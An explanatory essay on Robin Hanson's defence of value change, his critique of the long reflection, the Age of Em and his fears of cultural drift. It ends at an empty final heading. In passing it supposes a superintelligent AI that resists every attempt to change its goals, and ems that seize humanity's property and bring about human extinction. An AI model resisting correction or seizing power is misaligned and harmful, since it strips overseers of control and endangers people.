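# Robin Hanson's defence of value change and his critique of the long reflection

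## What are value drift and the long reflection?

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and the author of the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He spent nine years at Lockheed and NASA. George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* lists his job there as research programmer, and the author's note in Google Play's *Robin Hanson* says he did artificial intelligence research. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of working computer emulations of human brains.

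Hanson argues that human values have always changed, that our descendants will want very different things from us, and that trying to prevent this would do more harm than allowing it. In 2021 he used that view to criticise the long reflection, a proposal that humanity should postpone its largest irreversible choices, perhaps for thousands of years, until it has worked out what is valuable. The two ideas need separate explanations because a person can worry a lot about changing values and still think the long reflection is a mistake.

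### How values drift

Value drift is change over time in what people, societies or their successors want, whether or not earlier generations would approve. The change can be for better or worse. For example, the spread of the conviction that slavery is wrong was value drift, and the loss of that conviction would be too.

Hanson's usual example is the move from foraging to farming over roughly the past ten thousand years. In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), he describes mobile foraging bands as having no social classes. Weaker members joined together against anyone who tried to dominate, and the band discussed its problems until it agreed. Farming peoples, on his account, lived under empires and under elites who were not embarrassed to owe their position to tradition and power. Then industry made people rich, and attitudes began to move back toward those of foragers. Hanson's earlier *Forage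 vs Farm Future* connects the same contrast with the World Values Survey, an international poll of attitudes. He thinks the contrast captures fairly well how rich and poor countries differ in that survey.

To test the story, Hanson asked three large language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to classify each as a move toward forager ways, toward farmer ways, or neither. Of the changes classified as one or the other, 37 percent went toward forager ways between 1400 and 1726, 59 percent in the next century, 65 percent in the century after that, and 89 percent in the last hundred years. This is weak evidence, because the same models picked and scored the changes, and their training data probably included Hanson's theory. But the claim that values differed greatly between a forager band and an agrarian empire is much less contentious than his explanation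 of why they did.

Some changes of preference are too shallow to worry anyone. In a debate that Lantz wrote up in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a speaker named Katja does not mind if her taste in food changes, since she would still be eating food she likes. She would mind if she stopped valuing having food she likes. One could use her distinction to argue that foragers and farmers wanted much the same things, such as security, but pursued them in different conditions. How much historical change counts as value drift therefore depends on how abstractly one describes the values.

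The cause of a change in values matters as well as its size. An argument can change what someone wants by giving them a reason they find good. Technology can change values without persuading anybody, by making one way of life easier and another useless. Competition can make a set of values common without any individual changing their mind, if the people who hold those values win more wars or raise more children. Chance also plays a part, since people gain and lose influence for reasons unrelated to the merits of their values.

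In *On Value Drift*, Hanson (2018) attributes value change to competition, random shifts in who holds influence, drift within individual minds and the shared drift of whole cultures. Technology and wealth alter the pace of all of these, and entrenched systems slow them down. He does not list argument separately, and it could at most be part of the drift within minds and cultures. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* concludes that because arguments about values are not the strongest pressure on values, we should expect values to change regardless of those arguments.

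The decline of slavery shows why this matters. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, often cites Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery as necessary for some people to have good things in life. MacAskill considers this a deep moral mistake that we have since recognized. A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) gives a less flattering explanation, which is that rich people today have little use for slaves because they have machines and paid help. If MacAskill is right, later values have some claim to be better because better reasons produced them, whereas if the commenter is right, technology happened to push values in a direction we like and could next push them the other way. *Moral Teleology* (2023) offers a position in between. It argues that cultural evolution, with the right institutions, consistently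 drives societies toward moral improvement, so a change could be an improvement even if no argument caused it.

Hanson is less hopeful about the direction of value change. In 2018 he wrote that the historical trend looks like a random walk, in which each step is independent of the last. The typical distance from the start of such a walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, without limit. So anyone whose regard for other people's values falls quickly as those values get more distant should expect the far future to be very wrong. Drift need not trouble people who discount the future steeply or whose regard falls slowly. Hanson expects matters to get worse for everyone else, because values drift faster when society as a whole changes faster.

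Hanson's forager story is hard to reconcile with the claim that values follow a random walk. If 89 percent of a century's changes went in one direction, they form a trend, in this case back toward an earlier state. Both claims can be true only if drift has a direction for a few centuries at a time but none in the long run.

### Three responses to future change

If Hanson is right about how much change is coming, we could respond in three ways. We could try to keep present values fixed, so that our descendants and their machines go on pursuing what we want now. We could postpone irreversible choices until humanity has reflected on what it ought to want. Or we could let values go on changing, through some mixture of argument and accident, and live with the results. Hanson prefers the third. In 2018 he counted value drift, for now, among "those possibly lamentable facts of life that we cannot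 change", and he judged a world government, which might stop it, too hard and dangerous to try.

Fixing present values would be a deliberate form of value lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future and later change becomes very hard or impossible. Lock-in can also happen without anyone planning it, for example if one regime gains power over everyone and never loses it.

AI bears on this through alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what its makers, its users or humanity want. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe the problem as properly aligning AIs with "an appropriate set of values", a phrase that leaves open which values are appropriate. An AI that served its users' wishes would follow those wishes as they changed, while an AI given the values of one year and protected against all later editing would keep those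 values. Hanson grants that designers might build such protected AIs, with values stored redundantly in small, insulated modules. Even so, he expects the values of the whole AI population to drift, because some systems would gain influence and others would lose it. Preventing this drift permanently would require some authority over all the systems.

Hardly anyone defends such a freeze. The closest is a commenter on Dai's post who worries about optimising too hard for any set of values and tentatively suggests basing the limits on what humanity values as of 2026. The commenter reasons that if almost everyone later came to want things that people in 2026 hate, some all-consuming ideology would probably have taken over. But the commenter also recognises that past civilisations following the same rule would probably have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives to husbands.

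MacAskill rejects a freeze for much the same reason, since he thinks our own moral views probably contain errors as bad as Aristotle's. He also rejects the proposal to get AIs under control and then tell them to work out what is right and do it. Although he is sympathetic to moral realism (the view that there are moral facts to discover), he called this proposal reckless in a 2018 podcast because it would close off options too early. He wants to postpone certain decisions so that nobody's present values, ours included, become permanent. An argument against preserving the values of the 2020s for ever is therefore not an argument against his position.

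### The long reflection as its proponents describe it

MacAskill and Toby Ord, also a philosopher, are the proposal's main advocates. MacAskill described it in interviews in 2018, and Ord discussed it more fully in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord's strategy for humanity, which *What is existential security* reproduces from the book, has three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security is a state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. During the long reflection, people work out what kind of future would be best. They then act on the answer, which might mean settling other galaxies.

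Security comes first because a long reflection gives catastrophe a long time in which to happen. Ord's numbers make this vivid. If we cut the risk to 1 percent per century and held it there, we would last another 100 centuries on average. A reflection of 10,000 years would then have only about a 37 percent chance of reaching its end (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). If each century's risk were instead a tenth lower than the last, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe at all would be

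(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905.

So the risk need not fall to zero, but it has to keep falling or settle at an extremely low level. MacAskill draws a second consideration from moral uncertainty. Extinction removes every option at once, whereas most questions about the ideal society will still be there in a thousand years. But if an ethical question proves too urgent to wait, Ord would have people explore it while they are still working on security.

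Dai doubts that the phases can come in this order. He thinks that humans are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and badly calibrated about both, and that repairing these flaws will take a very long time. Until then, nothing can guarantee that the reflection stays on course or that people don't end it early out of shared overconfidence. Security against that danger would come only near the end of the reflection, so it could not be a condition for starting it. Ord replied that he still favours dealing with current dangers and building good defences before starting to reflect, but he accepted that a strict sequence is a simplification. That concession seems right and important. Ord defines an existential risk as anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and a reflection that ended in confident error could destroy that potential.

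Lukas Gloor, who writes on reducing future suffering, raised a different difficulty in 2018 (reprinted in MichaelA (2020), *Quotes about the long reflection*). He argued that leaving moral questions to careful, well-meaning descendants helps only if such people end up in charge. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where they do not.

Estimates of how long the reflection should last differ by a factor of thousands, and EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists several of them. Ord wrote of "centuries (or more)" in his book. Hilary Greaves and colleagues, in a 2019 research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years, though they left open whether humanity's situation warrants a long reflection at all. Dai, in 2019, put it at thousands or millions of years. MacAskill spoke of 10,000 years in one 2018 interview and perhaps a million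 in another. He compared the delay to the time a person should spend thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is one part in 100,000, or about seven hours of an eighty-year life. Ord now says that thousands of years would be ideal, and he has calculated that we could wait for millions before losing an appreciable fraction of the future.

Ord's version of the long reflection is milder than these figures, or MacAskill's picture of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, might suggest. In the passages that MichaelA collects, Ord says that life and progress in most areas would continue, and he offers the Renaissance as a model, with its intellectual projects spread over centuries and many fields. People could act boldly before the reflection was finished, but they would need to be confident enough of the broad shape of their aim before each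 step that might lock in a large part of the future. In his 2026 replies to Dai, Ord limited the delay to radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy. Meanwhile, people would go on building narrower and safer tools; he gives Wikipedia and theorem provers as examples. He would also be cautious about giving the process a formal structure, since the moral progress of the last three thousand years had none.

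MacAskill and Ord both hope that the long reflection will lead people with different values to agree. If it does not, MacAskill would accept a compromise in which part of civilisation pursues art and flourishing while other parts pursue pure bliss. An interviewer asked Ord in 2020 whether the reflection might end up looking like ordinary politics. He answered that it would need to reach a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, and that today's political discourse falls well short of this.

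In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill has since proposed a looser idea called "viatopia", a halfway stage from which a society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. He now thinks the reflection might not last long in calendar time, because superintelligent AI could do a vast amount of thinking quickly. In this he now differs from Ord, who pictured the reflection taking place before anyone builds superintelligence, partly to avoid the risk of building it.

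Both versions allow values to change during the reflection, and their proponents expect this, but they want argument to drive more of that change than it has so far. The commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* would go further and hold back significant drift until we can judge which directions are desirable, arguing that a billion-year future leaves plenty of time to try. Ord asks for less, but he does not say how a society could keep technology, competition and chance from changing its values during centuries of deliberation.

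Ord's guiding principle is to minimise lock-in, but he admits that protecting humanity's options for centuries would require locking in at least a commitment not to destroy them. He proposes making that commitment very hard to overturn but not permanent, as constitutions allow amendment but set a high bar for it. Hanson's attack begins here, with the claim that any authority strong enough to hold back irreversible change for so long would be a world government, and might never be replaced.

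## Why does Hanson think a long reflection is a bad idea?

Hanson criticised the long reflection in a short *Overcoming Bias* post from October 2021, "'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea". EA Forum's bibliography dates the post 20 October but also lists a forum link to it from 3 October, so Hanson must have published it by then. He quoted at length from an earlier critique, Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020).

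Hanson argues that ordinary change becomes irreversible within decades, so only something like a world government could hold it back for centuries. He expects that people living under such a government would come to like an unchanging world. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could then keep it going forever.

### Small choices that nobody can undo

Hanson says that many small local choices are correlated across people and over time, as are the expectations and desires that go with them. Within a few decades they can add up to changes so broad and deep that they would be extremely hard to reverse, even where reversal is possible in principle. The private car is an example. Each household that bought one made a small choice that it could take back, and no single purchase looked like something humanity should stop and think about. But shops, employers and house-builders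 adjusted to the cars, and after a few decades, doing without them would have meant rebuilding much of a city.

Agriculture is a much older and larger case. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi argues that competition pushed humanity into farming. Farming produced more food per acre, so farmers outnumbered foragers when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming, although early farmers ate worse and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

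One forum commenter thought that Hanson was relying too much on changes that are reversible in principle. The commenter suggested that a long reflection could allow most of these, even ones that are very hard to undo, and forbid only changes that nobody could ever undo. Hanson answered that irreversibility depends on how much cost and coordination a reversal would need. If we allow enough of both, it isn't clear that any choice short of total extinction is irreversible, and on that reading the commenter's rule would forbid almost nothing.

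Hanson seems right about social change, but his answer does not cover some physical cases. Because the universe is expanding, a probe that left fast enough would eventually pass beyond the reach of anything that chased it. If it could copy itself, whoever launched it could take over distant galaxies, and no later generation could stop them. A superintelligent AI that resisted every attempt to change its goals might be nearly as hard to reverse. So one can draw the commenter's line, but only around cases far from everyday life, and it would not affect most value drift.

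Ord draws the line in roughly that place. In a 2026 comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he complained that Hanson attacks a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technologies and choices until they are proven safe or the reflection is over. The complaint is partly fair, because Hanson wrote of "allowing only the changes required to support philosophical discussions", which is much stricter than anything in *The Precipice*. But Hanson also quoted a passage where Ord asks for confidence before each step that could lock in much of the future, and Ord's examples include genetically improving our biology. People might come to want such improvements gradually, as individual clinics offer them, which is how Hanson says large changes usually happen. Another forum commenter gave the example of ageing. It is hard to imagine governments funding Alzheimer's research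 while forbidding, for a thousand years, any treatment that lets people live past 120.

Ord can accept a lot of ordinary value drift because he expects the untidy moral progress of the last three thousand years to continue if humanity avoids traps. Hanson's point about small choices is therefore a stronger objection to stopping value drift than to Ord's main aim of delaying a short list of technologies.

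### Would it take a world government?

Hanson argues that holding back correlated change for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war, asteroids or pandemics. A rule against irreversible social change would cover what people build, buy, teach and want, whereas an arms treaty covers only a few governments and some thousands of warheads. Hanson thinks coordination on this scale would deserve the name "world government".

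Ord had tried to avoid this conclusion in *The Precipice*. He warned that a world government with a single point of control could increase existential risk, through global totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values. He guessed that a bare minimum of binding international constraints would be enough to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone. But this guess is about how to reach existential security, not what would restrain the world during the centuries of reflection afterwards.

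Stocker doubted that security could come before reflection. In the passages Hanson quotes, he asked whether anyone could eliminate existential risks without making momentous and irreversible decisions, which might include setting up a global government or accepting a global hegemon. The reflection was supposed to inform decisions of that kind. According to the EA Forum's summary of this criticism, lowering risk always means giving up some options. If so, planning two separate stages may make no sense. Stocker also expected that many people would have to sacrifice short-term gains, and that authoritarian institutions would have to stop them from acting in their own rational self-interest.

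Assadi gives the most careful account of the alternatives. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives it in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and he names three things that could prevent one: a world government, strong coordination among many separate powers, or technology that favours defence so heavily that a group can ignore its rivals. Without any of these, he finds it difficult to see how humanity could choose its future. If that is right, then

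P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Suppose someone gives each safeguard an even chance of appearing if the earlier ones have failed. That person must then put the chance of an unchosen future at one in eight or higher. The even odds are invented, and Assadi defends no particular figures.

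Hanson therefore moves a little too quickly from strong coordination to world government. Separate parties have coordinated successfully before. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited their own licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. States have cut their use of ozone-destroying gases without a world government to force them. But in these cases it was fairly clear what counted as cheating. Checking software is harder. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest about an imaginary disarmament inspection. The winner wrote an innocent-looking program that let an object with very little fissile material pass as a nuclear weapon. And when millions of households gradually come to want something new, no one is cheating.

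A defensive advantage can let a group keep its way of life without anyone else's agreement, as foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans could before farmers had ships that could reach them. A similar advantage in the far future might let one group reflect in peace, but it would not make others join in.

World government is the most obvious of these routes, and Assadi is as wary of it as Hanson is. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable because there would be no outside world to compare it with and no rival for it to fall behind. Caplan added that rulers find it easier to avoid all change than to pick out the changes that threaten them. A long reflection of the kind Hanson describes would make avoiding all change their official duty.

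Hanson does allow that we might slow change in a few limited areas, for limited times, to get a bit longer to think about especially important actions. This would seem to permit one forum commenter's suggestion of a decades-long moratorium on transformative AI, agreed after a catastrophe had frightened the American and Chinese governments, while work on disease and poverty continued. Hanson's exception is fairly close to Ord's short list of delayed technologies. The main difference is that Ord would ideally have his delays last for thousands of years.

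### Would anyone want to leave?

Hanson expects that such an authority, if it worked, would change the people who live under it. They would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to see it as proper and even ideal. The policy is meant to keep values from changing by accident, but it would itself shift them towards support for the policy.

One forum commenter objected that Hanson underrates how much people like things to stay as they are. Most of human history was far more static than the period since the Industrial Revolution, and substantial political movements today aim to slow or reverse change. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people could not bear a long reflection, but it supports Hanson's case, because people who settle easily into a static society will be slow to vote to leave it. Stocker had raised the same worry, asking why people who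 had spent 10,000 years on shared philosophy would ever choose to give it up.

Lastly, Hanson argues that if the regime could end only by strong consensus, any small group that liked it could veto its end. He sees "a very real possibility" that it would continue for ever. The premise is reasonably fair to Ord, who has said that the reflection needs to reach a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years.

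An example with invented numbers shows how much a veto can lower the chance of ending the reflection. Ten blocs vote once a decade on whether to end it, and all ten must agree. If each bloc independently has an 80 percent chance of voting to end it, a vote passes with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If each bloc's chance is 50 percent, a vote passes about once in 1,000 tries. The table adds a case in which the blocs are less willing to end the reflection, and a rule that requires only seven of them to agree.

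| Chance that each bloc votes to end | All ten needed: chance per vote | Average wait | Seven needed: chance per vote | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 93 years | 88% | 11 years |
| 50% | 0.1% | 10,000 years | 17% | 58 years |
| 20% | 0.00001% | 98 million years | 0.09% | 12,000 years |

At 80 percent the veto hardly matters, because the regime would end within a century on average and would have about a 0.3 percent chance of surviving fifty votes. Even at 50 percent, the average wait is about as long as the reflection MacAskill proposed. A veto on its own only delays the end of the regime. For the regime to last more or less forever, people would have to become much less willing to end it, so Hanson's conclusion depends heavily on his claim that they would grow attached to a static world.

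Real blocs would not vote independently. Under a unanimity rule, a single bloc that will never vote yes reduces the chance of passing to zero. But blocs that argue with one another for centuries might come to share the same view, and then the chance that a vote passes would be closer to 80 percent than to 11.

The softer rule makes permanent stasis less likely than a stricter one would, but it also makes it easier to stop too soon. A seven-bloc rule would give people a new chance every decade to end the process out of the overconfidence that Dai fears. A commenter on Hanson's blog suggested something like the softer rule, with the most dangerous tenth of technologies off limits until two-thirds of humanity voted to unlock them. Ord would adopt technologies one at a time, as people find safe versions of them. This avoids staking everything on one vote, but somebody would still have to judge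 each case.

Another of Hanson's views is hard to reconcile with the idea of a regime that never ends. Assadi notes that Hanson has suggested a world government might rot, as firms, legal systems and old software do, because it would face no competition. A rotting government might rule badly for a very long time, but it might also collapse, which would end the reflection without a vote. Assadi observes that a world government could last a million years before breaking up and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will support life.

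### What waiting could cost

Hanson also worries that a civilisation determined to stop value drift would never settle other stars. Rulers on Earth could not control settlers many light years away. The settlers' values would change, and they might one day compete with the people they had left. A government that wanted to prevent this would have reason to let nobody leave, and humanity might spend the next billion years in one solar system. Hanson would rather accept some drift than accept that outcome.

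A commenter on Hanson's AI risk discussion, who wants to hold back value drift until we can judge which directions are desirable, replies that preventing drift for a million years is very different from preventing it for a billion. Humanity could spend a million years trying to learn which changes to welcome. If it had learned nothing by then, it could give up and let values evolve, with 99.9 percent of the billion years still to come. This argument assumes that humanity would still be able to let values evolve, which Hanson doubts.

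His doubt also undermines the argument that waiting loses little. If the only loss were the delay itself, one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future, a reflection would be worth having even if it cut the chance of a permanent mistake by only a hundredth of one percent. But suppose, to invent another number, that there is a 5 percent chance that the regime never ends, and that a future stuck in it loses nearly all its potential value. The expected loss is then about 5 percent of that value, five thousand times the loss from the delay alone. The case for a reflection therefore depends much less on its planned length than on whether it would lower the chance of a permanent mistake by more than it raised the chance of permanent stasis, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

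Permanent mistakes could be very large. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay defending a faster version of the long reflection, points out that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have spread slavery across the galaxy. It also compares two theories of population ethics. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while critical-level views add up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. Suppose a trillion people each have a welfare of 1, and the threshold is 2. A totalist would score this world at plus one trillion, and a critical-level theorist would score it at minus one trillion. If the critical-level view is right, a civilisation that accepted totalism and filled the universe with such lives would make things worse with every person it added.

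The same essay concedes that freezing progress for a thousand years is not tenable. Like MacAskill, it expects AI to speed up the thinking, perhaps achieving more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. Hanson's concession might cover a delay that short, and people would have little time to grow fond of it. But this plan differs from Ord's, which puts the reflection before superintelligence. Faster thinking also would not help if the problem is a lack of evidence. One reader replied to *For A Deep Reflection* that every step of reasoning might be wrong, so a long chain of steps that is never checked against the world will probably end in error, in morality as in other subjects. This reader would have humanity reflect while it expands. Stocker had similar doubts about solving moral philosophy in isolation.

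Dai defends a delay with no end date. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* he offers that name as an alternative to both "AI pause" and "long reflection", partly because "reflection" suggests that people just need more time to think, whereas he believes the people themselves are the problem. He sees them as driven largely by zero-sum competition for power and status, and thinks that in most places morality works as a status game that discourages careful philosophy. In his view, such people cannot safely build or oversee powerful AI, or serve as the standard for its values. His main hope is that humans, who have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long time, will continue to do so if nobody gets the power to derail that progress permanently.

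Hanson could agree with Dai's condition, since a world government is the most obvious holder of such a power. But somebody would have to stop everyone else from building powerful AI in the meantime. Dai mentions large-scale coordination only in parentheses, as another thing humans do badly. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* replied that coordination is the real bottleneck, because containing the risks and running any self-correction both depend on it. It is also unclear when the correction would end. When someone asked how we would know that humans had become safe, one answer was to look for a predictive model of society's stability, which nobody has built yet. A sceptic took this to mean "never" and called the idea a non-starter.

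One forum commenter agreed with Hanson that the long reflection is rather dystopian, but preferred even an endless one to destruction by AI, or to the severe drift that might follow if people could copy and edit emulated minds ("ems") under economic pressure. Hanson, by contrast, wrote that he would take an unconstrained age of ems over an eternal reflection. Another participant asked whether he would at least prefer a century of reflection followed by an em age with sensible constraints. Hanson did not accept that either, because he had no great confidence that the constraints people chose after a long reflection would improve the em age or later ages.

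## Which changes in values does Hanson accept, and which does he oppose?

Hanson would choose the age of ems over an endless reflection, and he has defended it as a future worth having, despite its long hours and very low wages. Since 2024 he has also warned that our own richer and gentler culture is changing in ways that could bring it down. He can accept emulated workaholics as descendants, but he says the change in how many children people want scares him.

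### How cheap copying would change people

An em starts as a scan of a particular person's brain, detailed enough for a computer to simulate it neuron by neuron. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes the consequences in a review of *The Age of Em* (Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review*, 2016). An em needs no food, can live in virtual luxury and can run much faster or slower than a human brain. Most importantly, it is easy to copy, so a firm that wants a thousand programmers can find one very good programmer and make a thousand copies of her.

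Copying drives wages down because skilled labour stops being scarce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hardware for one em costs $100 a year and its work is worth $500 to an employer. Somebody will make more copies and offer their work for $400, then somebody else will offer $300. The wage stops falling at about $100, where one more copy earns only enough to cover its hardware. Hanson notes that almost all humans lived on subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago.

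Employers would copy the people who produce the most for a given amount of hardware, so most ems would descend from a small number of exceptional humans. Employers would select for attitudes as well as talent. An employer might copy a rested worker every morning, have the copies work all day and delete them at night, while the original stays on holiday. Many people would refuse because they see deletion as death. But the few who didn't mind could fill every such job, and their attitude could become nearly universal among ems without anyone changing their mind.

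Hanson links forager values to wealth. Ems would be poor and face fierce competition, so he expects their values to be closer to those of farmers. In Alexander's summary, our descendants might be "less progressive and open-minded" than we are. This could happen within a year or two of calendar time, although fast ems would experience thousands of years. Biological humans would mostly be rich retirees living on their investments.

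Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and for at least 10 percent once he allowed for the chance that they would not. One assumption was that ems would arrive before human-level AI. Alexander doubted this in 2016, and AI has since advanced far faster than brain emulation. That weakens the book as a prediction, but one can still ask whether the world it describes would be worth having.

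### Is the em world worth having?

Hanson presents himself as an expert on facts, not on values. In *My Questions For Bryan*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he asked critics to judge the book by how well its forecasts follow from standard academic theories, whatever they thought of the scenario. Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason, put Hanson at the 20th percentile of academics for accuracy. Caplan thinks employers would copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90 percent of the book's details wrong. Hanson answered that low wages, city sizes and many other details hardly depend on the ems' personalities.

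Still, Hanson does more than forecast. In passages that Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), he writes that ems need not suffer hunger, sickness or hard physical labour, and that poverty would hurt less where nearly everyone was poor. He advises readers who dislike the em world to look at it first from its inhabitants' point of view. When Caplan complained that the book's attempts to calm readers backfire, Hanson replied that his job was to keep important considerations in front of readers, and that he had no duty to make them like the result. Caplan later accused him, again on Econlib, of praising the em world and, when challenged, saying that he was only describing it.

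Hanson's advice to take the residents' point of view is sensible, but their approval would be weak evidence that their world is good, because employers would have chosen them partly for liking this kind of life. If employers copy only people who enjoy an eighteen-hour working day, many workers will be content even if their world lacks other things that matter.

Alexander grants that such a world is hard to object to on utilitarian grounds. He criticises people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value, and thinks they are imagining values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science-fiction story set in a society that had legalised rape and saw opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining such a society. Alexander gives Hanson credit for describing a future that does upset people, but he isn't sure Hanson deserves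 credit for not being upset by it. He asks whether we may defend our values simply because they are ours, while admitting that they are "provincial and arbitrary".

I would not expect any fact about contented ems to answer this, since Alexander isn't claiming that they would be unhappy.

A drawback of this position is that it would also have allowed foragers to prevent farming, and farmers to prevent modern society.

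Alexander's greater fear is that competition would lead employers to alter human minds as well as choose among them. They could edit ems to suppress sexual desire, keep them permanently focused as if on stimulants, or control their reward centres directly. He sees the em world as an early stage of what he calls the Ascended Economy, in which companies run by algorithms trade with one another and no person benefits. He draws this idea from the writer Nick Land.

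In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Alexander was expressing the usual forager preference for leisure over work. He pointed out that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, is just the sort of person employers would want to copy in an em economy. He also argued that our mental habits exist because they helped our ancestors compete. Breaks make people more productive, letting the mind wander helps them notice hidden problems, and love and sex help them form alliances. In a competitive economy, there would therefore be reason to adapt these habits before discarding them.

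This is a decent argument about the early em era, and Hanson claimed no more than that. One commenter replied that an em that did the same work with 10 percent less processing power could take over a whole industry, so research into trimming minds would be extremely profitable. Thousands of subjective years would allow a lot of trimming. Hanson's reply also omits Alexander's worst case, in which an employer controls what a worker is able to want. That would be disturbing even if the worker had plenty of leisure.

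Hanson defends ems by appealing to values we already hold. He says that we celebrate workaholics today, so we should be able to see value in work-focused ems. This argument would do little to defend descendants who had nothing we admire.

### What Hanson's ratings mean

In June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three situations on a scale from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson took the question about extinction to mean that Caplan was asking for the value of the entire future, so he changed the first situation and treated 0 and 10 as the worst and best cases.

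| What Caplan asked about | What Hanson rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as it currently exists | Humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
| The age of em as the book describes it | We reach the em stage and have a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| The age of em, ending in human extinction within one year | The same, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

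Much of the gap between the two scores comes from what Hanson thinks could follow the em era, so the 5 and the 2 are not scores for daily life as an em and life today. But he counts the loss of all biological humans as a thirtieth of what we gain by reaching that era.

On Econlib, Caplan objected that this treats imminent human extinction as a minor drawback of progress. He said extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

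Hanson answered that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. He also mocked the idea that only creatures containing many oxygen atoms could be conscious or matter morally. If ems count as people, a small deduction makes sense, because eight billion humans alongside five trillion ems would be about 0.16 percent of the population. But if ems are not conscious, human extinction would remove everyone whose life had value, and 4.9 would be absurdly high. The ratings therefore depend on a question about consciousness that Hanson had tried to keep out of his book.

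Even if ems are conscious, Caplan's horror is reasonable, because killing eight billion people could be monstrous and still leave a world with nearly as much value as before. Hanson rated the outcomes but did not say which ways of bringing them about are acceptable.

Nor is the extinction case far-fetched. Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property. About a hundred generations of fast ems could pass in one human year, so the chance within that year would be

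1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Hanson argued that ems might leave human retirees alone because both would rely on the same laws and financial system. He later told Caplan that this was a reasonable hope and that he could promise little about what would come after the em era.

### The warning about cultural drift

In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) worried that our norms are changing fast, mostly from causes other than reasoning. "Maladaptive" means tending to make a population or culture shrink or fail in its circumstances. He calls the process cultural drift, in which shared norms change and selection among competing cultures no longer corrects them.

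Hanson argues that humans succeeded by copying one another. Practices that helped a group survive tended to spread, even when nobody knew why they worked. In passages quoted in Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says that this process needs enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and in the culture itself. He thinks we have lost both. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, which are now merging into a single culture led by a world elite. Because of peace, health and wealth, cultures hardly ever die. Meanwhile, the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and we admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

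Hanson thinks technology and business still evolve well because a firm can try a new method by itself and rivals can copy it if it works. A household can't test new norms about marriage, schooling or status alone, because these norms depend on what everyone else does. If a harmful norm spreads everywhere, no neighbouring culture is left to do better without it. Hanson suspects that a world government would rot for the same reason, since it would have no rivals.

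Falling fertility is Hanson's main example. If women average 1.4 children, when a stable population needs about 2.1, each generation is a third smaller than the last, and after five generations 13 percent of the original number are left. Hanson expects innovation to stop in about 50 to 100 years as population falls. He thinks insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would eventually replace the rest of the population. A group of 400,000 that doubled every twenty years would number about 400 million after two centuries and 13 billion after three.

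The fall in births is much better established than the collapse. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson uses, says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson says Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but he doubted that it would come in time. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls this too pessimistic, and AI progress during 2026 supports that view. One commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* expects that the Amish would change if they grew that large, and that liberal branches would split off.

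### What could correct the drift?

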